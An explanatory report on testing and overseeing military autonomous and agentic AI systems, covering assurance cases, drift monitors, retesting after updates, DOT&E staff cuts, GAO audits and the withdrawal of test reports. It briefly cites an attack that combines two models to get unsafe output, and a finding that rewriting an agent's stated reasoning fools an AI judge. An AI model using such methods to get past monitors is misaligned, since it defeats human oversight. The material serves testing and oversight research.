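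The Department of Defense advises breaking a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It also advises listing "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and answering each one. One defeater for the drone is that the enemy's jammers may be stronger than the ones on the range. The team could answer it by measuring how the receiver performs under stronger jamming, or it could narrow the claim. Assurance cases take a lot of work to write and keep up to date, and the department concedes that it is hard to calculate how much confidence to place in a whole case. They can also be one-sided, so it helps if someone who doubts the drone lists the defeaters.

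### Four changes that break the argument

| Change | Example | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The developers install a new recognition model | The developers |
| Mission | The unit starts looking for mortar crews on foot | The unit, if it knows what the test covered |
| Environment | The unit moves from farmland to desert | The unit |
| Enemy | The enemy builds better decoys | Perhaps nobody, until missions fail |

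After any of these changes, the record of 30 successes is still accurate, but the team can no longer assume that it predicts the result of the next mission. Only the first change produces a new version number, so a rule that requires a retest whenever the software changes would not cover the other three.

Not every change matters. If the system moves to farmland 20 kilometres away, the test result probably still applies. The team has to judge whether a change could affect the result, which is easier if it wrote down why it expected the result to carry over.

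### Eight assumptions under strain

The argument is hardest to make for agentic AI. This is software, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps, using other programs and remembering what it has done. Armed forces are starting to buy it for command and control, the work of directing forces. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

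Richard and colleagues asked whether existing test methods could support such a promise. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie those practices and that agentic AI weakens.

| Group | Testers assume that… | But an AI agent… |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | they can divide its possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | invents new courses of action |
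| | they can specify its inputs in advance | chooses which sources to consult |
| | its connections to other systems are fixed | may gain new tools and helpers after approval |
| Stability | repeated trials are independent samples of one process | builds each step on the last, and may carry memories between trials |
| | evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | changes as its memory fills up |
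| | its objective stays the same | reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | tests of the parts help predict the whole | passes free text to other agents, which interpret it as they run |
| Supervisability | a person can understand it and step in on time | may act too fast, and on too many things at once, for one person to follow |

The composability problem has some experimental support. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment, though not on a military system, in which two AI models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of an attacker's harmful requests. When the attacker used the two together, 43 per cent of attempts produced unsafe output.

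Richard and colleagues inferred their wider conclusions from how the methods work and how agents behave, rather than running a military agent through the 240 practices to see which ones failed. They also relied on public documents and about a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may already have answers to some of these problems.

### The fishing boat at the change of watch

In one of their scenarios, an AI agent maintains the shared map of ships and aircraft for a group of warships. It combines radar, sonar, aerial surveillance and allied reports, and decides which sensor to consult next. When one watch officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own inferences along with what the sensors observed, without marking which is which.

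Suppose a helicopter crew identifies a fishing boat at 02:00, and the boat then sails behind an island. At 02:50 a vessel of similar size comes out on the other side. The agent infers that it is the same boat and labels it "fishing boat". The officer who takes over at 04:00 sees the label and has no reason to doubt it. At 04:30 the agent has to choose which vessels a patrol aircraft should inspect, and it skips this one because the vessel is already identified. If the vessel is really an enemy patrol boat, the mistaken inference has prevented the inspection that would have corrected it.

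During testing, the agent started with an empty memory and might well have sent the aircraft. The software hasn't changed since, so there is no change to declare and no rule requires a retest. Erasing the memory at every change of watch would restore the system to its tested state, but the agent was bought for the ships partly because it remembers.

Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when approved and feeding it a sample of the live inputs. Here the copy would request the aircraft and the working agent would not, which would give someone a reason to investigate. The comparison can't show which is right, because the working agent may have stored something useful. Recording the source of each stored item would help the officer more directly, since the label would then read "fishing boat (inferred)". Richard and colleagues say developers seldom record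 this.

### Narrow claims and broad ones

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about a whole agentic system, such as "the agent keeps an accurate picture of the sea". They think testers could support four narrower kinds of claim once the methods mature. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| A bounded mission | The agent advises officers in this strait, using these sensors |
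| Correct steps as well as a correct result | It consults a second sensor before identifying a vessel |
| A rule enforced while it runs | Separate software stops it from marking a vessel as friendly without an officer's approval |
| Measured variation | In at least 45 of 50 runs from the same starting point, it identifies the same vessels as hostile |

The methods still need work. Testers may use a second AI model to judge whether an agent took the right steps, because people can't read thousands of logs. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, but not for certification. They also leave supervisability for later research because it requires experiments with human operators.

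Narrow claims are less useful in war because the enemy can push a system outside the conditions they cover. A claim that covers only missions with clear satellite signals, for example, no longer applies if the enemy jams them. The claim is still useful, provided the crew can tell when the drone has left the tested conditions and has something else to fall back on.

### A drone with fixed software

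The analysis excludes simple rule-based systems and older kinds of machine learning, so applying it to a drone whose software doesn't learn in service extends it beyond its original scope. Several of the eight assumptions hold much better for such a drone. Its objective and connections stay the same between updates, and it starts each flight with no stored memory of the last. Any change to the recognition software also comes with a new version number.

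The other assumptions are weaker than they look. The drone picks its own route, which partly determines what its camera records. Its parts can also fail in combination, as may have happened with the Navy's drone boats off California when software from different suppliers had to work together. Test evidence can go out of date even if the software stays the same, because the enemy and the landscape change.

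The conclusion about narrow claims therefore still applies, but less strongly. A claim such as "This version finds uncovered vehicles by day over farmland" can stay true for years, but whether "This drone can find the enemy's vehicles" stays true depends on what the enemy does to hide them, so controlling the software isn't enough to keep it true.

### Growth curves and an enemy who adapts

Developers often want to predict when a system will be good enough. The Department of Defense suggests fitting a performance growth curve to failures, wrong decisions or losses of control plotted over time, much as engineers do for reliability.

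A common choice is a power law. After the drone has flown *n* missions, the expected total number of failures is *N* = *λn*^*β*, where *λ* and *β* are constants estimated from the data. When *β* is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate, and when it is below 1, they become rarer as the developers repair faults. The failure rate at mission *n* is the slope of this curve, *βN*/*n*.

Suppose the drone had failed 20 times by its 100th mission and 30 times by its 200th. Doubling the missions multiplied the failures by 1.5, so *β* = log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.585.

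| Missions flown | Total failures | Failure rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 11.7% |
| 200 | 30 | 8.8% |
| 400 (forecast) | 45 | 6.6% |
| 800 (forecast) | about 68 | 4.9% |

The average failure rate over the first 200 missions is 15 per cent, but that figure includes many failures caused by faults that the developers have since repaired. If the customer wants a failure rate of 5 per cent, the developers can expect to reach it a little before mission 800.

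The forecast assumes that future missions will resemble past ones. According to the department, most of these models do not account for changes in the environment. An enemy who adapts is harder to account for than a change in the weather, because each repair that removes one way of defeating the drone gives the enemy a reason to look for another.

By mission 400 the curve predicts a failure rate of 6.6 per cent. If the enemy has learned to create a condition in which the drone fails 40 per cent of the time, and does so in a quarter of missions, the real rate is 0.75 × 6.6 + 0.25 × 40, or about 15 per cent. The developers could not have seen this coming from the first 200 missions, and tests against the same scripted jammer could show steady improvement throughout.

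A better plan is to plot the failure rate separately for tests against a scripted enemy and tests against a red team that may change its methods. If the rate falls in the scripted tests but stays level against the red team, the developers are only just keeping up with the red team. Forecasts remain useful for faults that an enemy can't influence, such as loose connectors.

### Testing after the system enters service

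The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after troops accept them, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible. It recommends monitoring systems in service, testing them regularly in realistic scenarios and letting red teams attack them. This takes staff and money, can disrupt operations, and creates a store of data that the unit has to protect.

Monitoring looks for drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or results. Suppose other sources confirm 90 per cent of the drone's reports at first, and the share then falls by one percentage point a week, as it would if an enemy improved its decoys a little each week. A monitor that compares each week with the average of the previous four, and raises an alarm at a drop of five points, will never go off, because the current week is never more than 2.5 points below that average. After 20 weeks the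 share is down to 70 per cent. A monitor that compares each week with the original 90 per cent would raise the alarm in week five. For this reason, Richard and colleagues recommend pairing any baseline that updates itself with a fixed one.

Armed forces can also agree in advance on events that trigger a retest. For the drone, a list might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New software, sensor or map format | Repeat every test that the change could affect |
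| New region, season or type of mission | Check whether the claim covers it, and test if it doesn't |
| The enemy captures a drone | Repeat the red team's attacks with inside knowledge |
| Intelligence reports a new jammer or decoy | Stage it, alone and with other threats |
| Confirmed reports fall by five points | Find the cause and restrict use in the meantime |

Giving test evidence an expiry date protects against changes that nobody noticed. Evidence about the battery might last two years and evidence about decoys three months. The team then renews the evidence or withdraws the claim. Richard and colleagues want each remaining uncertainty to have a named owner and conditions under which its evidence expires. If no one is responsible, the expiry date may pass and the unit may carry on as before. Richard and colleagues also point to medical devices, where the manufacturer and regulator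 agree on a limited range of changes before the manufacturer makes them. A test agency could likewise approve new maps in advance, provided they keep the old format and pass automated checks.

Nobody yet knows where to set these thresholds. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue, and the dates and percentages here are guesses. If the limits are too tight, units will have drones taken away for retests when they need them, and will learn to ignore the rules.

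When an update goes wrong, the unit can return to the earlier version. For a drone with fixed software this is fairly simple, as long as someone has kept the old files and they still work with the current maps and controls. But it also brings back the earlier version's weaknesses, which the enemy has had longer to learn. Going back is harder for an agent with a memory, because restoring last month's copy discards what it has learned since, and other agents may already have acted on the information the unit wants to remove.

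### A perception update for the drone

A month after the test, the developers send a new recognition model that can identify a type of vehicle the old one missed. The rest of the software is unchanged. The team must decide how much of its 60-flight test to repeat. This plan is one possible answer, not an official rule.

| Original evidence | Could the update affect it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Radio range, launch and landing | No | Keep |
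| Battery life | Perhaps, if the model needs more computing power | Measure it on the ground |
| Recognition of independent test images | Yes | Repeat in full |
| Netting and decoys | Yes | Replay old recordings, then fly nine missions |
| Navigation under jamming at dusk | Perhaps, because both programs share a computer | Fly six missions |
| Whole missions, including operators' checks | Yes | Fly ten missions |

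The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which separates critical software from the rest so that testers can do less work after a minor change. Isolation should keep a crash in the recognition program from spreading to the flight controls, but it doesn't help if the recognition program runs normally and sends the wrong answer to the program that writes the report. The update therefore needs a mission test even if the isolation is flawless.

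The replay takes little effort, and its results show why the team should look at individual cases. In recordings of 200 passes over vehicles, the old model found the vehicle in 180 and the new one finds it in 188, so the overall rate rises from 90 to 94 per cent. But the new model misses four vehicles that the old one found, all partly under netting at dusk. The recordings include only five such passes, and the old model found the vehicle in all five, while the new one finds it in one.

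An enemy can easily buy netting and wait for dusk, so the team uses its nine flights to test the updated drone against a netted vehicle at dusk. Suppose the drone misses the vehicle in six of them. The update's better average then hides a new weakness that an enemy could exploit. A unit that works mostly at dusk should keep the old version until the developers have fixed the new one, even though the old version will still miss the new type of vehicle. A unit that flies only by day could accept the update with a written restriction to daytime use.

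The six flights under jamming check whether an old problem has returned. If the drone has gone back to failing on 40 per cent of such flights, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the six will fail.

Ten whole missions without a failure would be weak evidence on their own, because the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The team can also use the original 30 missions as evidence about launching, navigating and landing if it can argue that the update did not change those functions. It should not report 40 successes in a row, because two different versions of the drone flew them.

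### The case for continuous testing

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, wants much more of this kind of testing. Its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) argues that testing should begin before a formal programme exists and continue through training and operations. It says a rigid approach tied to programme milestones will not work for AI in a changing environment.

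A programme bases its requirements on one assessment of the enemy threat, but its operational test comes years later, when the threat has changed. The board recommends that programmes fund permanent teams to track enemy capabilities. These teams can separate capabilities limited by physics, which change slowly, from those that depend on software. For example, a team can estimate a truck-mounted jammer's maximum power well before anyone knows how its software will choose which signals to jam.

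How quickly testers have to respond depends on the system, and the board gives three examples:

| System | How often it needs updating | Role of the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of major combat vehicles | Infrequently | Checks each update independently |
| Defence against improvised bombs | Within days or hours | Reviews the results of automated tests |
| Electronic warfare that reacts to the enemy | In real time | Tests limits on inputs and outputs in advance |

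Once the enemy starts experimenting with netting and decoys, the imaginary drone's recognition software belongs in the second row, even though the drone seems to belong in the first, where the board considers today's test methods generally adequate. Armies change their netting and decoys much faster than their tanks.

### GAO's recommendations and their cost

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that Pentagon policy lagged behind these ideas. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared test policies with the practices of leading companies, which test a product repeatedly as they develop it. Pentagon policy required repeated cybersecurity testing for every programme, but it required the overall test plan to be iterative only for programmes using a special pathway for buying software. The Defense Science Board had found in 2024 that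 no weapon programme was using that pathway.

In most of its 13 recommendations, GAO asks the Pentagon and the armed services to involve testers when a programme first plans how to buy a system, to test in repeated cycles with digital models, and to collect users' opinions throughout. Access to models also matters for retesting. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

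The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Army and the Air Force accepted all of theirs, although the Air Force said existing policy already covered some of what GAO recommended. The Navy rejected a requirement for formal agreements on how users would give feedback during testing. It said that sailors already help choose the tasks and conditions for a test under its policy, but GAO disagreed that this was equivalent.

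The Pentagon also asked what the changes would cost and save. GAO gave no estimate and said that the Pentagon needed to weigh the costs itself, which leaves a gap in the case for continuous testing. GAO examined policies and the documents of eight programmes, but did not measure whether repeated testing finds more weaknesses. The comparison with companies is also limited, because an enemy who finds a weakness has good reason to hide it, unlike a customer, who complains when a product fails.

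The Defense Science Board notes that digital models sometimes cost more than the live tests they would replace, as happened when the Navy planned shock trials for the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford.

If each test flight of the drone costs $2,000, the original 60 flights cost $120,000 and the 25 flights after the update cost $50,000. Testing monthly updates would cost $600,000 a year, as much as 30 new drones at $20,000 each. Testing quarterly updates would cost $200,000 a year, but a known weakness could go unfixed for three months. An army with 40 drones might reasonably choose quarterly updates and spend the savings on spares. For an army with 4,000 drones that all share the same weakness, monthly tests would be cheap compared with the fleet's $80 million price.

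## Who tests, who decides and who may read the results

An army that retests its drones every month needs people to run the tests and someone with the authority to keep a faulty drone out of service. In the United States, different people do these jobs.

| Job | Who does it | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the system | Program manager | Budget, schedule, contracts and repairs |
| Run the test | The service's operational test agency | Detailed plan, trials and first evaluation |
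| Oversee the test | DOT&E | Approval of the plan, and a second evaluation |
| Decide what happens next | Milestone decision authority, usually a senior acquisition official | Whether to produce or field the system |

Suppose the imaginary drone is on DOT&E's oversight list. Under Department of Defense rules, the test agency must submit its plan at least 30 days before the test, and the test cannot start until DOT&E approves the plan. If the jammer breaks and the team wants to drop the jammed flights, it needs DOT&E's agreement. If nobody from DOT&E can be reached in time, the test lead may make the change and report it afterwards. If the team loses data that the plan required, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement.

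The agency and DOT&E then analyse the results separately. DOT&E sends its report to the Secretary of Defense, the decision authority, the services and the defence committees in Congress. The most expensive programmes cannot enter full production until it has done so, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. An official who reads that a drone fails under jamming can still buy it, though the committees in Congress will have the same report.

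### Keeping testers apart from the programme

A program manager has to deliver a system on time and within budget, and a bad test result threatens both. In an earlier example, a safety monitor interrupted six of 40 missions, so the drone's success rate could have been anywhere from 75 to 90 per cent. If the drone needs 80 per cent to pass and its funding expires in September, the program manager has a strong motive to argue, perhaps sincerely, that the interrupted missions would have succeeded. A tester whose career doesn't depend on the drone can more easily report both figures.

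Testers are only partly separate from the program they test. The program manager still has to budget for the test, and testers join the planning team early. A tester who has advised the developers for three years may find it harder to fail their drone, which is a good reason for people who were less involved to do a second analysis.

DOT&E is not fully independent either. It advises the Secretary of Defense, who is also responsible for getting weapons to the troops and can cut its staff.

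### Hegseth's case for speed

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense's operational test office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with its contractor support to end within seven days. He projected savings of more than $300 million a year. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and argued that these did not help the department deploy the best systems quickly. In a video quoted by DefenseScoop, he said the aim was "that warfighters get what they need faster".

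Hegseth put the reasoning more directly that November, in a speech quoted by Defense News (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon would accept a greater chance of buying flawed equipment so that soldiers get it sooner. Soldiers whose drone is still in testing may have to scout the road themselves. The enemy may also change its equipment during a long test.

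Testing can save time overall if it is likely enough to find a serious weakness. Suppose a test delays the drone by two months, but finding a serious weakness avoids six months out of use after an enemy discovers the problem. The test then saves time on average if it has more than a one in three chance of finding such a weakness. If the test takes only two weeks, the break-even chance is about one in twelve. This calculation leaves out deaths, which are a reason to test if soldiers might die when the drone fails, and a reason to hurry if they might die while waiting for it. Waiting does much less harm in peacetime.

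Hegseth's memo gives no example of a weapon that DOT&E delayed and no estimate of the time the cuts would save. His argument for speed may be right in general, but he doesn't show that DOT&E caused the delays.

### The former directors' reply

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the last two directors before the cuts, answered in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (September 2025) that less testing can slow the adoption of new technology, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. Delivering a drone in March gains no time if it goes unused until September. They also warn of false confidence, when a good demonstration or a contractor's report hides a weakness that then appears only in combat.

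Users may distrust an untested AI system that works or trust one that doesn't. Schmidt and Guertin expect both, and think that realistic tests and clear limits would reduce both. They give no figures on how often commanders leave untested equipment unused, so the size of that effect is unknown. They also have a stake in the dispute, because they ran the office and Schmidt approved the Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

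Their most practical objection is to the timing of the staff cuts. Like the Pentagon, they want more automation and simulation in testing, but they argue that few projects have yet demonstrated true operational testing with these tools. Cutting staff first could leave the Pentagon without testers or working tools. Hegseth's side could reply that a fully staffed office has little reason to automate. But the order required dismissal notices within seven days, which left almost no time to find out which tasks software could take over.

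GAO concluded in its December 2025 review of test policies, which MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* summarises, that earlier and repeated testing could help make acquisition faster. An early test might delay the drone by two weeks but avoid a year-long redesign.

### What GAO found in June 2026

The GAO's audit of the reorganisation (GAO-26-108859), published on 30 June 2026, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests.

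| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered, 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Rapid-acquisition efforts on the list | No comparable figure | 15 of about 110 in February 2026 |

The first row overstates the loss of people, because many of the 126 posts were empty. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 82 civilians before the order, or about 3.2 listed programmes for each civilian. With 173 programmes and 45 civilians, the ratio is about 3.8 if every post is filled. With only 30 civilians, it would have been 5.8.

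The average of 3.8 doesn't measure expertise. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both, and Defense News reports that they mentioned gaps in electronic warfare expertise in particular. A reviewer who knows little about jamming might approve a test of an autonomous system that uses only one weak jammer in one place. The cuts were also uneven. According to GAO, posts for land warfare fell from 19 to five by January 2026, while those for cyber assessment fell only from ten to nine.

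Contractors once filled some of the gaps in expertise, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. When the Pentagon stopped work on one support contract, it disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months. The data were in a repository that the Institute for Defense Analyses managed for the department.

The oversight list lost 92 programmes. DOT&E removed some because their testing was complete, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because it judged that they no longer needed oversight, so the shorter list doesn't mean that 92 weapons escaped scrutiny. But some of the removed programmes were major systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office says the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, one of the service's highest priorities, was cut from operational test oversight.

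The third row matters most for systems that the Pentagon wants quickly. The rapid route (the middle tier of acquisition) lets a programme skip some of the usual steps. If a programme on this route is on the oversight list, DOT&E must approve its test strategy before the programme formally begins. The other 95 or so programmes don't need that approval. Their own services may still test them well, but DOT&E will not check. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the rapid route to avoid testing requirements.

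GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", but it did not confirm any case of this. Some of its evidence came from staff who had watched colleagues lose their jobs, which may have made them more pessimistic. But the lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because the audit lasted six months, many weapons take years to reach the field, and an office with fewer people will document fewer shortfalls even if there are more of them.

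GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of rapid programmes and whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for test data. Congress had already required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. It had also ordered a report on the effects of the reorganisation, but DOT&E missed the deadline and had still not delivered the report by May 2026.

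### Ten military AI projects

A second GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, concerned the people who build AI systems. GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives their answers:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
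| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The first answer may be a good sign, even though it sounds alarming. Nearly any AI system has risks in operational use, so a team that has identified some has at least looked. The other four teams may have built safer systems or may not have looked yet. Some of the projects were still at an early stage.

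The answer about monitoring is more worrying, because if the imaginary drone's program manager doesn't know who will monitor its results, an enemy's improved decoys could go unnoticed for months. The tenets are guidance from a 2021 memo, but the Department of Defense instruction on operational testing separately requires program managers to develop a process for detecting drift in service. Ten selected projects can't show how common this problem is among the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects.

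The office that should help these teams was also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. The office's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap.

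The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A team will struggle to weigh those risks unless it monitors its system and knows what the system gets wrong.

### The withdrawal of 25 years of reports

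On 30 July 2026 DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military access card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

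It is reasonable to worry that test reports could reveal a weakness when read together. Suppose one report mentions that a drone navigates with a certain camera module, another that a different drone with the same module got lost in poor light, and a third that the range lacked the equipment to test this properly. Each fact is fairly harmless alone, and the officials who cleared each report may have had no reason to look at the others. Together, the facts suggest where an enemy should start looking. A patient analyst could always have made this connection, but AI greatly reduces the work of searching for thousands like it.

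Withdrawing old reports does little about this, though, because an adversary has had up to 25 years to copy them. POGO found that the files were still on the same public website on 17 August and that the department had removed only the links. The argument for withholding future reports is stronger.

Critics also say the withdrawal is illegal. By law, DOT&E must give Congress a version of its annual report that is "unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls", and a second law requires the Pentagon to post online any unclassified reports to Congress. In a letter published on 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

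They worry more that secrecy removes the pressure to fix problems. Congress uses the reports in funding decisions, and published findings let voters judge those decisions. A budget analyst told Military Times that it was "suspicious" for officials to gut the office before asking for much more money (*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The Pentagon says defence partners keep their access. But a small company without the required access cards can no longer easily learn from a competitor's failed test, and may build the same fault into its own drone.

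Keeping a weakness secret protects troops only until an enemy finds it another way, for example by watching a few flights. If secrecy delays the repair, the troops may be worse off than if the finding had been public. If the repair would take ten years either way, publishing what triggers the failure mostly helps the enemy.

By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had restored the reports. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that leaders of the armed services committees were still negotiating the 2027 defence bill in late November, and that Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Democratic control may give Warren and Norcross more influence. The Air Force has also withheld performance data, declining since 2025 to say how often its KC-46A tanker aircraft is fit for its missions, according to Defense Daily's *No Word on Whether KC-46 MC Rates Have Improved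 Since 2024*.

### Middle courses

Publishing everything and publishing nothing are not the only choices. The Pentagon could separate the fact that a system has a weakness from the details of how to trigger it:

| Reader | What they could see about the drone |
|---|---|
| Public | It has a serious navigation weakness that the Army has not repaired, and the test included 60 flights |
| Defence committees in Congress | The failure rates, the cost of a repair and the date the Army promised it |
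| Units that use the drone | The conditions to avoid and what to do if they occur |
| Developers and testers | The full logs and the steps that reproduce the failure |

The law already requires an unclassified version, which implies a similar arrangement. An enemy can learn something even from the public line, and officials may be tempted to make it so vague that voters learn nothing from it. A fixed format would help because readers would notice an empty row more easily than a missing sentence.

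Another option is to delay publishing the details. Security researchers who find a flaw in commercial software often tell the maker privately and publish once the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes. The deadline would have to be longer for weapons, because an army may need years to refit a fleet. But without a deadline, an army could keep a weakness secret by not repairing it.

Officials set a precedent after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they briefly took the same annual reports offline but still gave news organisations printed copies. Doing so again would slow mass collection while still letting outsiders read the reports, though it would not stop a determined adversary.

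The Pentagon's concern justifies checking each new report against earlier ones before publication, perhaps with the same kind of AI an enemy would use, but not withdrawing every report since around 2000, including those on weapons no longer in service.

### What the report should tell the person deciding

Whoever else may read it, a test report has to help one official choose whether to field the drone, field it with restrictions or wait. The Department of Defense requires reports to cover the test conditions, methods, limitations, data, evaluation and practical recommendations. For the drone before any repairs, a one-page summary might look like this:

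| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the team test? | One software version, flown by ordinary crews |
| How does it do in ordinary use? | No failures in 30 representative missions, so the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent |
| How does it do against an enemy? | It failed in eight of ten flights when jammed over snow, and in eight of 20 when jammed at dusk |
| What would an enemy need? | One jammer, and perhaps a few flights to watch |
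| What did nobody test? | Full-strength jamming, false satellite signals and poisoned training data |
| What have the developers repaired? | Neither weakness so far |
| How can a unit limit the harm? | Get a second source to confirm positions reported at dusk or over snow |
| When do these answers expire? | With new software, a new region or a new enemy jammer |

The official also needs to know how well the unit would do without the drone. A drone that fails 40 per cent of the time under jamming at dusk may still be the better choice if soldiers on foot fail half the time and some of them get shot. Testers can make this comparison by having some crews carry out the same mission without the drone. If they didn't, they should note in the report that the comparison is missing.

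If the test agency and DOT&E disagree, the official should see both conclusions and the reason for the difference. For example, one may have counted interrupted missions as failures while the other left them out. A compromise figure would hide the disagreement, so the official would not know to ask about it.

In their report, the testers should leave the choice to the official, who knows things they don't, such as whether a war is likely next month. The official should then record the decision and the reasons for it. If the official fields the drone with its two weaknesses, the crews who launch it need to know about both, so the warnings, including the one about dusk, should be in a document they are cleared to read, even if the rest of the report is secret.
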